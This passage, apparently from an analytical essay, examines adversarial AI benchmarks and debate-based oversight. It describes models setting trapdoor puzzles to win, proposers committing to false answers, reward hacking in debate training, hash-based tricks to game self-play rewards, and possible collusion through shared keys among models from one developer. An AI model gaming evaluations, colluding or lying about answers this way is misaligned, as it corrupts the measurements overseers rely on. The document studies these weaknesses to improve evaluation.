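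Using more critics, with different instructions, would probably help. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested six models on olympiad proofs that human experts had graded. The average of a model's accuracy on sound proofs and its accuracy on flawed ones ranged from 77% to 88%. Models sometimes repeated a faulty argument and approved it, or filled a gap with an argument of their own and then marked the proof correct. One prompt made use of this gap-filling by telling the model to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was substantial. With a set of twelve such prompts, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, found all but a handful of 140 errors, compared with 108 using the strictest single prompt.

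That result is optimistic because Naik and colleagues searched for prompts that worked on those same 140 proofs. The prompts also produced false alarms on up to 37% of correct proofs. False alarms matter less in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking because a separate panel checks each claim. The method could therefore use critics that raise far too many false alarms to serve as judges.

None of this helps much if one model is far ahead of all the others, because no critic could find its subtlest errors. The experiment did not test that situation, since the four strong models were close together and, according to GPT-5.4, answered 97% to 99% of the questions correctly. Marro and colleagues accept that future critics may refute answers that today's critics cannot. They reply that testers can keep the old questions, run stronger critics on them and update the ratings. This would eventually correct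 the ratings, but it might happen only after people had made decisions based on the original ones.

Some wrong answers have no short witness. One counterexample refutes a claim that no number has a certain property, but no single number can refute a claim that some number has it, if the solver doesn't say which. A critic could still call the solver's argument obscure or find a faulty step in it. Neither objection helps much in judging an essay or a policy proposal, where the main fault may be that a better one exists. Marro and colleagues limit their claims to fields where wrong answers do have short witnesses, such as mathematics and algorithms, and caution against using the method for ethics or creative writing.

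### Debate before a judge

The idea that a limited judge can settle a dispute between stronger systems comes from research on supervising AI. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue before a human judge, who decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

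A debate can also produce a short witness when the critic doesn't begin with one. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes, and the same procedure works for the question about 2ⁿ − 2. The solver claims 168 numbers in total, 95 of them up to 500 and 73 above. A critic who has counted correctly replies that 95 is too low. The solver then splits the range up to 500 in half and gives a count for each part, and the critic again picks one with a wrong count. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, such as 341, and the judge only has to check that one. A range of a billion numbers would take about 30 rounds.

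In theory, this lets a judge settle much harder problems. A judge limited to fast computations can check a written solution to any problem in the class NP. Irving and colleagues show that with two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which is believed to be a much larger class. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But the honest debater might need an exponential amount of computation to defend the truth. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a modest amount, even if its opponent uses exponentially more. Marro and colleagues cite this result in support of their method, but it concerns computations that can be broken into steps a judge can check, and arguments in ordinary language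 don't always divide into such steps.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Their judge, an image classifier, identified 59.4% of the digits correctly from six random pixels. When two players argued for different digits and took turns revealing six pixels in total, the judge sided with the honest player 88.9% of the time. That fell to 74.4% when the dishonest player did not have to commit to a digit in advance.

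Critique-Resilient Benchmarking puts the burden of proof on the critic, so a solver wins if nobody objects. In Irving's game, a judge instead chooses between two debaters.

### Does debate help a weaker judge?

Debate seems to help human judges somewhat. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. By design, about half of the judges began with a mistaken view of the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Hearing from a single adviser, who might be arguing for either side, produced no improvement. However, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found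 that manipulative styles of argument shifted human verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right.

Results for AI judges are mixed. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers a possible explanation. In three of its five pairings of a strong debater with a weaker judge, adding a critic reduced the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those three, the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to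 establish a rule, but the pattern fits the worry about judges that rely on concessions.

In the same experiments, a single critique helped about as much as a debate with rebuttals. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found that rebuttals improved results on programming problems and visual puzzles but made them worse on formal proofs. The weakest judges may even do better without a debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), they scored 6.3% higher when the two advisers worked through their disagreement together, although stronger judges did slightly better with debate. The five turns per side that Marro and colleagues allow could probably be cut to one or two with little loss.

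All of these experiments used models that had not been trained to win debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to convince a weaker judge that its solutions to mathematics problems were correct. Without a critic, the model learned to convince the judge that wrong answers were correct, and its accuracy eventually declined. When they trained the same model to act as a critic as well, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was about two percentage points higher.

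This worked only with a limit on the length of critiques. In early trials without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Marro and colleagues partly guard against this by allowing a critique to be rejected if it makes too many claims. They never had to reject one for that reason, but their proposers had not been trained to win.

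## Challenges that rest on a secret instead of ability

A proposer can also win with a valid challenge that is hard only because the proposer knows something the solvers cannot work out. Han and colleagues call this a *private-information attack*. Suppose the proposer seals the number 7,316 in an envelope and asks, "What number am I thinking of?" The question has one right answer, the proposer knows it, and no critic will find an error in it. The solvers will fail, but their failure is not evidence about their ability.

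### Four kinds of secret

The number in the envelope is a pure secret, which no amount of reasoning can uncover. A *trapdoor problem* also rests on a secret, but less obviously. It is easy to build together with its answer but very hard to solve from the statement alone. For example, a proposer can multiply two 309-digit prime numbers and ask for the factors of the product. The multiplication takes fewer than 100,000 one-digit steps by the school method. Factoring the product takes roughly 2¹¹² steps by the standard estimate for ordinary computers, so a machine that did a billion billion steps a second would need more than 100 million years.

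Hash functions provide another trapdoor. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to get from the fingerprint back to a text. *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani, 2025) describes how this could ruin its own training game. In the game, a proposer alters a program and a solver must find an input that makes the two versions behave differently. The proposer chooses a phrase, such as "correct horse battery staple", computes its fingerprint, and adds a line that returns "Bananas" for any input with that fingerprint. The solver can read the fingerprint in the code, but finding a matching input by trial and error would take longer than the age of the universe.

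Without the secret, a solver with a realistic computer can't open a good trapdoor any more than it can see inside the envelope. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes the same point about encrypted messages, which no calibrated model can decipher correctly unless it breaks the cipher. Unlike the envelope, though, a trapdoor could be opened through an extraordinary discovery. Failure therefore tells us almost nothing about a solver's ability, although success would be strong evidence of it.

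A proposer can also gain its advantage by using more computation than the solvers. If it tries a million inputs to find one that works, and each solver has time to try only ten thousand, a solver will succeed about 1% of the time. If there is no shortcut, a more capable solver does no better than a weaker one.

Finally, copies of the proposer or related models may share a key that other models lack. The key could be an agreed password or a shared tendency to pick the same "random" number. This attack may be the hardest to notice, because some solvers succeed and others fail, as they would on a good challenge.

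The boundary between a trapdoor and a clever problem is not sharp. A reader commenting on *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* brought up the "Jewish problems", which Moscow examiners set to keep Jewish applicants out of university. These problems have short solutions that are very hard to find, and an examiner who had read the solution could pose one without great talent. Nobody can work out the number in the envelope by thinking, but a strong enough mathematician could solve one of these problems that way, as Tartaglia found Fior's formula.

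### Why a committed answer does not help

Commitment only stops the proposer from changing its answer, which it has no need to do in a private-information attack. It commits to the real factors, reveals them at the end and wins honestly. (A proposer that commits to a false answer causes a different problem.)

The other safeguards described so far don't help either, because they establish that the answer is right without establishing that a solver could have found it. In *The Token Games*, the sample solution would pass the program's test. The *MathDuels* verifier would find a single right answer, since a number has only one set of prime factors. A *LivingArena* judge would find the question clear and the derivation, a single multiplication, correct.

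### A duel with trapdoors

Suppose that in a 14-round duel in *The Token Games*, model A always sets trapdoor puzzles and model B always sets honest ones. A scores a point in each of its seven proposing rounds. B can score at most seven points in its own rounds, and A gains another point whenever B fails to solve its own puzzle. So A cannot lose, and B can draw only by stumping A in all seven of B's rounds.

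If B won its proposing rounds as often as GPT-5.4 did (60.4%, the best rate in the tournament), it would stump A seven times in a row, and so draw, in about 3% of duels (0.604⁷). A would win the other 97%. Even if A were so weak that B stumped it 90% of the time, A would win about half of the duels and draw the rest.

B's best reply is to use trapdoors too. Each model then wins its own seven rounds and the duel ends 7–7. Since a puzzle with a trapdoor never scores worse than one without, whatever the opponent does, models that play only to win should all use trapdoors. Henniger and Poesia count a draw as half a win for each side, so their formula would give every model the same rating. The record of solved puzzles wouldn't help tell the models apart either, because none of them would have solved any.

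If only some models use trapdoors, the ratings mostly reflect which models use them, so GPT-4o could finish above GPT-5.4. In *MathDuels*, trapdoors would distort only the ratings for writing problems. A problem that every solver fails hardly changes the solvers' ratings relative to each other, but it raises the rating of the model that wrote it, which counts for half of the final score.

### Models did try it

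The instructions to proposers in *The Token Games* do not forbid trapdoors, and the examples that Henniger and Poesia publish include several. GPT-5.4 beat Grok 4.20 with a six-line puzzle that amounted to factoring a large number. GPT-5.5 set a puzzle based on elliptic curves, which much of modern cryptography uses, and DeepSeek set small RSA puzzles of the same kind.

There were other cases like these. Henniger and Poesia had a model label the puzzles by topic, and it found cryptography in 51% of GPT-5.5's puzzles and hashing in 48% of GPT-5.4's. The three models that later attempted all the valid puzzles solved 45% of those labelled cryptography, compared with 94% of those about manipulating digits.

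Most of the published examples were poor trapdoors because the proposers had to write them without running code. A good trapdoor needs exact arithmetic on very long numbers, so models often used constants they remembered instead, which other models may remember too. The intended factor in GPT-5.4's puzzle was 2¹²⁷ − 1, one of the best-known large primes. GPT-5.5 built a puzzle on Bitcoin's first block. Searching for the answer could take more than four billion hash computations, but Claude Opus 4.7 recalled the published answer, 2083236893. In its elliptic-curve puzzle, GPT-5.5 got one digit of a 64-digit constant wrong and lost the round.

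With programming tools, a model could build a proper trapdoor in seconds. Xu and colleagues gave four strong proposers such tools in one *MathDuels* experiment. The solvers, which could also run code, got 21.8% of the answers wrong, compared with 21.1% when the proposers had no tools. The paper concludes that tools cannot inflate a problem's difficulty. But a proposer that asked for the factors of a 617-digit number would have pushed the error rate close to 100%. The experiment shows only that these four models didn't do so, although their prompts described a competition and didn't limit the kind of mathematics. This result is reassuring about current models used without further training, but less so about models trained to win.

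### AI's First Exam

The same weakness appears in a proposal for recognizing *artificial superintelligence* (ASI), meaning AI far smarter than people. *Measuring ASI*, an essay from February 2026, suggests that the AI should write an exam for us. An AI is "obviously an ASI" if it can write a test that meets three conditions:

1. People cannot answer the questions, even experts with search engines, software and other language models.
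2. People can easily verify and understand the answers once they see them.
3. The AI has the answer key.

Factoring meets all three. Nobody is known to have factored a well-made 617-digit product of two primes, anyone with a computer can check the factors by multiplying them, and whoever made the number has the factors. A short program like those that generate encryption keys can write such an exam in about a second, and it is not superintelligent. One reader of the essay posted a number of this size as a suitable question because an ASI could perhaps factor it. Factoring it would be remarkable, but that would test the AI as a solver, while the proposal is to assess the AI that writes the exam.

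Both models tested in the essay set challenges that relied on secrets. Gemini 3.1 Pro claimed to have thought of a 20-word sentence about AI and gave the initial letters, the total Scrabble value and the sum of the characters' numeric codes. Countless sentences might fit these clues, but Gemini's own does not quite fit, because its character codes add up to 14,016 instead of the stated 14,048. Gemini had counted the initial capital M as lowercase. Claude Opus 4.6 listed ten words, and the task was to find the rule behind them. When it wrote the answer key, it stated a rule, found that the first word broke it, and wrote that it could not reliably serve as its own answer key.

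The author then added a fourth condition, that the AI must be able to solve its own test without the key. This excludes the key-generating program and is also the most promising defence for a tournament.

### Giving the challenge to a fresh copy

A new copy of the proposer, without its notes, attempts the challenge, and the proposer gets credit only if the copy succeeds. This rules out challenges that rest purely on a secret, since the copy doesn't have it. It also rules out trapdoors and, if the copy has no more computing time than the solvers, challenges whose answers took a long search to find.

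Henniger and Poesia in effect ran this test when they gave the models their own puzzles again, though the results did not change any scores. The number of winning puzzles that passed is the number solved by either the opponent or a fresh copy of the model that wrote the puzzle, minus the number solved by the opponent.

| Proposer | Winning puzzles | Solved by a fresh copy | Solved by neither | Rounds won as proposer | Rounds won if only puzzles that pass count |
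|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 431 | 332 | 99 | 60.4% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 273 | 254 | 19 | 38.2% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 241 | 195 | 46 | 33.8% | 27.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 205 | 131 | 74 | 28.7% | 18.3% |
| All 18 entrants | 2,090 | 1,611 | 479 | 16.3% | 12.5% |

At least 77% of the wins did not depend on the proposer's notes, and the four best proposers would keep their order if the other wins were not counted. GPT-5.5 wrote the most cryptography but would lose the smallest share of its wins, which fits the impression that its trapdoors were mostly weak. Henniger and Poesia regard the puzzles that nobody solved as genuinely difficult. They may be right, but a puzzle with a proper trapdoor would also go unsolved.

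The test can also reject fair challenges. A model that starts from the answer may write a fair puzzle that it can solve only half the time, and a test with a single attempt would reject half of these puzzles. Allowing more attempts makes a lucky guess more likely. If the secret is a number from 1 to 4, a copy of the model that gets eight attempts will guess it at least once about 90% of the time.

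A shared key is the more serious gap, because a fresh copy has the same training as the proposer. It may well think of 2¹²⁷ − 1 for the same reason the proposer did. Requiring a model from another developer to solve the challenge would close this gap, but it would also deny credit to a proposer that is ahead of everyone else. Henniger and Poesia looked for signs of shared keys and found none. Solvers were only half a percentage point more likely to solve a puzzle from their own developer's models, a difference well within chance. This is evidence against accidental familiarity, but models that deliberately try to help others from the same developer might do much better.

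### Restricting how proposers build challenges

Organizers could give proposers and solvers equal computing budgets. This would remove challenges that are hard only because finding the answer takes a lot of computation, unless the proposer did the search before the tournament. It would not stop challenges based on factoring, which a solver would still fail with a trillion times the proposer's budget. *The Token Games* did not equalize budgets. GPT-5.4 produced about 22,000 tokens per call and Grok 4 Fast about 2,200, so part of the performance gap between them may reflect how long they worked. For training, Miceli Barone and colleagues suggest always giving the proposer more resources than the solver, so that the proposer never runs out of harder challenges. That makes sense when the proposer is a teacher, but in a measurement it gives the proposer an unfair advantage.

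Public randomness would take some choices away from the proposer. The proposer would write a template with blanks, and a source that nobody controls, such as a lottery draw, would fill them in. If the draw determines the number to be factored, neither the proposer nor anyone else knows its factors in advance. This works only if a program can compute the answer or check it without a key, and the challenge may turn out to be impossible. The template can also hide a trapdoor. Miceli Barone and colleagues take the starting programs for their game from a public collection, partly to discourage needlessly obscure code, but a proposer could add the "Bananas" line to almost any of them. None of the tournaments described so far has tried random parameters.

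Bans on known trapdoors are easier to apply. *Absolute Zero* (2025), a system that trains a model on programming tasks of its own making, rejects programs that use certain Python modules, including the standard one for hashing. This ban is meant to make the programs safe to run, so its use there does not test whether it would keep out secrets. A list of banned modules would not have caught GPT-5.5's elliptic-curve puzzle, which did all the arithmetic in plain Python, or DeepSeek's RSA puzzle, which needs only a built-in function. Banning whole topics would exclude much legitimate number theory and still leave other trapdoors. For instance, a proposer can list 200 random sixty-digit numbers, secretly add up half of them and ask which ones make that total.

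Organizers could also require proposers to disclose how they built each challenge. Disclosing this before the solvers answer may give away the solution, so proposers would usually have to do it afterwards, when a judge could cancel any win that rested on a secret. *The Token Games* already collects an explanation from the proposer that the opponent never sees, which would make an audit possible. But the judge would have to recognize a trapdoor from the description, even though many fair puzzles also start from the answer, and a dishonest proposer could describe a different method. Disclosure is still only a proposal, and it would bring back the reliance on judges that program-checked puzzles were meant to avoid.

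### Paying nothing for unsolved challenges

When models train on challenges they set themselves, there is a strong reason to avoid trapdoors, because a solver learns nothing from tasks it never solves. Miceli Barone and colleagues recommend asking the proposer for challenges that the solver solves about 30% of the time. In their experiments, though, they kept the target at maximum difficulty because their proposer never became good enough to overwhelm the solver. In *Absolute Zero*, the proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, but nothing if the solver's attempts all fail or all succeed. *CompassPlay* (2026) calls this kind of reward common.

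A rule like this makes "What number am I thinking of?" worthless, but not "Which number from 1 to 4 am I thinking of?" If solvers succeed by luck with probability p and the system makes eight attempts, the proposer's expected reward under the *Absolute Zero* formula is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸.

The second term removes the reward when all eight attempts fail. With four numbers to choose from, p is 0.25 and the proposer's expected reward is 0.65, almost the maximum for any guessing game.

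*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes how a proposer could do this in software, where one role plants bugs and the other repairs them. The proposer can write a test that passes at random one time in five, whatever the solver does. Requiring tests to give the same result every time doesn't solve the problem, because a test can derive its verdict from a hash of the solver's code, which gives each repair a fixed but unpredictable verdict. The argument is theoretical, and the paper notes that a proposer might not find this strategy if it is unaware of the game. It recommends basing challenges on real software and stopping the training before the proposer learns to exploit the rules.

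Both tricks work because the reward depends only on how many attempts succeed. Strong and weak solvers are equally likely to guess a secret that none of them knows, so a reward for separating them would be zero.

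## Rewarding questions that split a panel of solvers

In SepaRank, which Han and colleagues presented in July 2026, a proposer puts one question to several solvers and earns more points the more widely their answers differ. It earns nothing if every solver is right or all do equally badly. The researchers want a rating system that needs no judge and also works outside mathematics and code. They call the approach *adversarial psychometrics* and expect models that are better at dividing a group to be more capable in general, since a proposer has to understand what the others can do and how they will respond.

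### One round

1. The proposer writes a public question with two possible answers, 1 and 0 (usually yes and no), and commits to one of them.
2. Each solver on the panel gives an answer and a confidence between 50% and 100%. A solver that answers yes with 80% confidence reports 0.8, and one that answers no with 80% confidence reports 0.2.
3. The proposer earns a *separation score*, which is four times the variance of the reports.
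4. Each solver pays a Brier loss, measured against the committed answer.

If m solvers report p₁ to pₘ, with average p̄, and the committed answer is y, then

separation score = (4/m) × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²

loss of solver i = (pᵢ − y)².

Suppose five solvers report 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. Their average is 0.58 and the variance is 0.126, so the proposer earns four times that, or 0.50. Five reports of 0.5 have no variance and earn the proposer nothing. The same is true of five reports of 0.95, so an easy question is worth as little as an impossible one. Multiplying by four puts the score on a scale from 0 to 1, because numbers between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25. Five solvers cannot split evenly, so the highest possible score is 0.96, when three report 1 and two report 0.

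The committed answer, which nobody checks for correctness, affects the solvers' rewards but not the proposer's. In the example, the five solvers lose 0.30 on average if the proposer committed to yes and 0.46 if it committed to no.

Every model proposes once per round. Han and colleagues take each model's separation score and its average loss as a solver, and calculate how many standard deviations each is from the average across all models, with a lower loss counting as better. The model's score for the round is the mean of these two numbers, and its rating is the sum of its scores over all rounds. The rating therefore measures the model only relative to the others in the same game.

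### Why a secret should earn nothing

The proposer could turn the number in the envelope into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the number in my envelope even?" No solver can work this out. A solver minimizes its expected Brier loss by reporting q, the probability that the proposer committed to yes. Solvers with the same evidence arrive at the same q, so their reports have zero variance and the question earns nothing. This holds for any q. For example, "Am I thinking of 3, out of the numbers from 1 to 4?" also earns nothing, because every solver should report 0.25. By contrast, under the reward in *Absolute Zero*, a guessing game with four numbers earned almost as much as a guessing game can.

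The same reasoning applies to trapdoor questions. A proposer could multiply two huge primes and ask whether the middle digit of the smaller one is odd. Without the factors, every solver does best by reporting a probability of about 0.5, so the panel doesn't split and the proposer earns nothing. In *The Token Games*, asking solvers to factor the same number would have won the proposer a point each time.

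This argument requires the solvers on the panel to be calibrated and to know equally little about the secret. Han and colleagues assume that calibration does not get worse as intelligence rises, so that sufficiently intelligent solvers all end up reporting the same probability. Weaker solvers may report different probabilities, and the separation score cannot distinguish their guesses from knowledge.

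| Reports of five solvers | What could produce them | Separation score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Everyone admits ignorance | 0 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | One overconfident guesser | 0.16 |
| 1, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Two overconfident guessers who disagree | 0.40 |
| 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Two solvers who share a key, know the answer, or happen to guess alike | 0.24 |

The proposer earns more when two solvers guess and disagree than when both know the answer. Guessing does hurt the solvers in the long run, because a solver that reports certainty about a coin flip loses 0.5 on average, while one that reports a probability of 0.5 loses only 0.25. But that penalty doesn't reduce the proposer's reward.

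### Are models calibrated enough?

The most direct evidence comes from *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions with four options and asked how sure they were of their answers. A quarter of the questions had answers that nobody could work out by thinking, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. On these, the high-performing models reported 25% confidence, which is the chance of guessing correctly. Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst calibrated of the 15, was slightly underconfident. A SepaRank proposer that asked about the kiosk would probably have earned very little.

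Flash-Lite did much worse on questions that looked answerable. It was badly overconfident about spatial puzzles and about exact words in well-known books, such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*. Its Brier score over the whole test was 0.367. Guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence would have scored 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. To exploit a secret, a proposer should therefore hide it in a question that resembles ordinary recall rather than in an envelope, because only some solvers will hedge.

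The results of ffrench-Constant and colleagues mostly favour SepaRank, because calibration generally improved with ability. Within each generation the larger model was better calibrated, and the two best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both scored 0.103. But newer models were not always better, since Flash-Lite did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models.

Frontier models can also be overconfident, despite their ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit removed 13, the model gave itself a 61.7% chance on average and settled 10.3%. Its Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.35, while reporting 10.3% every time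 would have given 0.09.

Some of that gap comes from how the model selected the problems. A model that picks problems on which it has high confidence will be overconfident on many of them. But a SepaRank proposer selects in much the same way, since it can search the public record of earlier rounds for topics that made solvers disagree. The proposer needs only a few topics on which solvers are badly calibrated, even if they are well calibrated on average.

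Overconfidence does harm only when it differs between solvers, because five reports of 0.9 on a secret still have no variance. Differences in confidence seem to be large. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six frontier models guessing writers' ages, found that for five of them, stated confidence either was unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. Average confidence differed widely and consistently from model to model. Suppose five such models know nothing about a question, and each guesses a side and states its usual confidence in it. If their reports are 0.95, 0.1, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, the proposer earns 0.39.

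Strong models also differ in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that when GPT-5.6 Sol could not answer a factual question correctly, it guessed instead of declining 92% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-6 Astra. This is weaker evidence than the studies of confidence, because a guess is not a stated probability and either model might have given its guesses a low probability.

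Longer reasoning probably improves calibration. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence matched actual accuracy more closely in reasoning models. Models that did not reason also gave cruder estimates, 91.4% of which were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models. Han and colleagues ran their main experiment at the lowest reasoning settings to save money, but their assumption about calibration is least secure at those settings.

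### Secrets that some solvers know

Calibration does not prevent collusion if some solvers know more about the secret than others. Two solvers that share a key with the proposer can report 1 while the other three report 0.5, and all five are perfectly calibrated. The proposer earns 0.24, the two accomplices lose nothing, and the other solvers lose 0.25 each, so sharing the key raises the ratings of the proposer and both accomplices.

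Even the answer to "What number am I thinking of?" is easier to guess than it looks, because models favour some numbers. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the exact probabilities with which open models, many of them small, pick each number when asked for a random one. For numbers from 1 to 10, the favourite was 7 in 28 of 33 tests of models trained to follow instructions. If a proposer asks whether its number is 7, two solvers that know about this habit might report a probability of 0.9, and three that don't might report 0.1. The proposer's reward would then be 0.61.

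Whether this is cheating is debatable. By the researchers' own reasoning, it could count as a fair test, since predicting another model's habits is part of understanding it. With larger ranges, it looks more like a shared key, because related models may be able to predict a model's favourite number when more capable, unrelated models cannot. Choosing between 1 and 30, one small Google model picked 17 with near certainty when Ansari started its reply for it. For ranges above 10, though, no number was the favourite in more than 42% of tests.

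### Joining questions and choosing panels

Han and colleagues point out that a proposer can also combine many questions that barely divide the panel into one that divides it sharply, such as "Are all 40 of these statements true?" Suppose three solvers are 99% sure of each statement and two are 95% sure. Asking about one statement earns the proposer about 0.0015. If the solvers treat the statements as independent, their confidence in all 40 is 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.67 and 0.95⁴⁰ = 0.13, and the proposer earns 0.28.

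When a question asks whether all of a set of statements are true, the spread it can produce depends on the ratio between the solvers' doubts. Here the ratio is 5 to 1. If the two groups were 95.5% and 95% sure, no number of statements would move their reports more than about 0.04 apart. The researchers' claim that joining questions like this can push an arbitrarily small difference towards the largest possible spread is therefore too strong for this kind of question. A threshold question works better. Suppose one solver gives each statement a 70% chance of being true and another gives it 60%. If asked whether at least 65 out of 100 such statements are true, the first should report 0.88 and the second 0.18. With enough statements and a suitable threshold, any consistent difference can be pushed towards the largest possible spread.

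Such a question may be fair, because judging 40 statements correctly takes more knowledge and care than judging one. Long tasks separate strong systems for the same reason. But joining statements magnifies differences in habit as well as knowledge. If solvers hedge slightly differently on secrets, joining a hundred secrets could earn a lot, even though one alone earns almost nothing. None of the models in the experiment tried this.

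A proposer can also score easily by separating the weakest solver from the rest. If four solvers report 0.95 and one reports 0.05, the proposer earns 0.52 without showing which of the four is best. Han and colleagues draw stronger solvers more often to direct proposers towards the leading models. They multiply each model's weight up or down according to its recent scores. According to arxiviq, a newsletter that summarized the paper, the weights change every five rounds, and a small share of uniform sampling ensures that every model can still be drawn.

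With 11 models and panels of five, this can have only a mild effect, because each panel includes half of the proposer's rivals. The weights also depend on scores that a shared key can inflate. The researchers outline another version for fields that change over time. Two proposers each question the same group of solvers, and the one with the higher separation score gains rating points as if it had won a game of chess. This would let researchers add a new model without rerunning the whole tournament.

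### Twenty games

Han and colleagues tested SepaRank with 11 models from five developers in two kinds of game. In program games, the proposer writes a Python program that returns 1 or 0 and commits to one of those outputs. The program must finish within two seconds of computing time and cannot use any of 30 banned modules. In question games, the proposer can ask anything in up to 2,000 characters. They ran ten games of each kind, with 20 rounds per game and five solvers per question. If every proposal was usable, each kind of game produced 2,200 questions and 11,000 reports. No model had tools. Proposers could write up to 100,000 tokens per question, about 12 times as many as solvers could use to answer it.

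Many of the published questions are general-knowledge trivia. One asks whether France borders Brazil (it does, in French Guiana), and another whether Windsor in Canada lies south of Detroit (it does). Neither is near the limit of human knowledge, so the experiment tests how the scoring rule behaves among existing models but provides little evidence about whether it would still work beyond human ability.

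According to arxiviq, GPT-5.5 won the program games with a total of +12.9 ± 1.5, ahead of GPT-5.4 (+9.7 ± 1.8) and Qwen3.7-Max (+3.3 ± 2.8). GPT-4o-mini came last (−6.9 ± 2.2). The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over the ten games. GPT-5.5's total amounts to beating the field by about 0.65 standard deviations in an average round. Its lead over GPT-5.4 is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.008), but the order further down is much less certain, since Qwen3.7-Max's interval runs from 0.5 to 6.1.

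The same two models led the question games, and GPT-4o-mini was last again. These games were noisier, and chance could easily explain the gap between the leaders (p = 0.76). But the two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.93, and both broadly agreed with the order on ordinary benchmarks. Han and colleagues attribute the poor results of Kimi K2.7 and DeepSeek V4-Pro to the low reasoning setting, since both models improved when allowed to reason.

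GPT-4o-mini favored the wrong answer 40% of the time and had an average loss of 0.388. A solver that was wrong that often and always claimed certainty would lose 0.40, so GPT-4o-mini hardly hedged. With overconfident guessers like this on the panel, a question about a secret could earn a reward.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the third-lowest loss as a solver, 0.095, but finished only fifth in the program games because its questions gave solvers too much help. Comments appeared in 92% of its programs, and 70% explained the computation step by step, so solvers mostly agreed on the answer. According to arxiviq, Opus earned an average of 0.086 per question. A question about a pure secret would have earned nearly twice that if one solver had guessed overconfidently and the other four had hedged. Opus may be unable to write divisive questions, or it may just tend to write clear ones, and the rating does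 not distinguish between these possibilities.

### False commitments

The researchers ran every program, so they could check whether the output each proposer committed to was the real one. Overall, 87% of commitments were correct, and this share did not change as the games went on. Opus 4.8 was correct 97.5% of the time. GPT-5.5 was wrong most often, 41% of the time, according to arxiviq. It alone accounted for more than a quarter of the false commitments, if all its programs were usable.

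Han and colleagues found that questions with false commitments earned 2.4 times as much as those with correct ones. They suggest that the proposers manufactured disagreement between solvers that worked out the program's output and solvers that anticipated a trick. This may well have happened, but the ratio doesn't measure how much a lie adds. Solvers report before they learn the commitment, so a false commitment cannot affect how widely they split on that question. The ratio could also reflect GPT-5.5's strength, since it was both the best model overall and the one that committed falsely most often. Some false commitments must also have been honest mistakes, since proposers had no tools, and the programs behind those mistakes could have been confusing enough to divide the panel anyway.

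GPT-5.5 reused the same template, sometimes with a correct commitment and sometimes with a false one, so mistakes do not explain everything it did. One of its programs, which arxiviq describes, uses "not a number", a special value that Python treats as unequal to itself. The program puts this value in a list and checks whether the list equals itself. The list does equal itself, because Python first checks whether the two entries are the same object. GPT-5.5 committed to the correct output in one game and to the wrong one in another.

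The rules also give a proposer a reason to lie that is unrelated to separation. In the first example, the proposer earns 0.50 whichever answer it commits to. But the panel leaned towards yes, so committing to no raises the solvers' average loss from 0.30 to 0.46. This improves the proposer's relative rating, because ratings compare models with each other and the proposer does not answer its own question. If solvers tend to be right, committing to the false answer usually increases their loss.

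Well-calibrated solvers could make unpredictable lying unprofitable, at least for the separation score. Suppose a fraction a of the panel knows the true answer and the rest have no idea. With an honest proposer, the first group reports 1 (or 0), the rest report 0.5, and the proposer earns a(1 − a). If the proposer commits to the truth only with probability h, the solvers that know the truth should move their reports towards 0.5 by the same proportion, and the score becomes

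a(1 − a)(2h − 1)².

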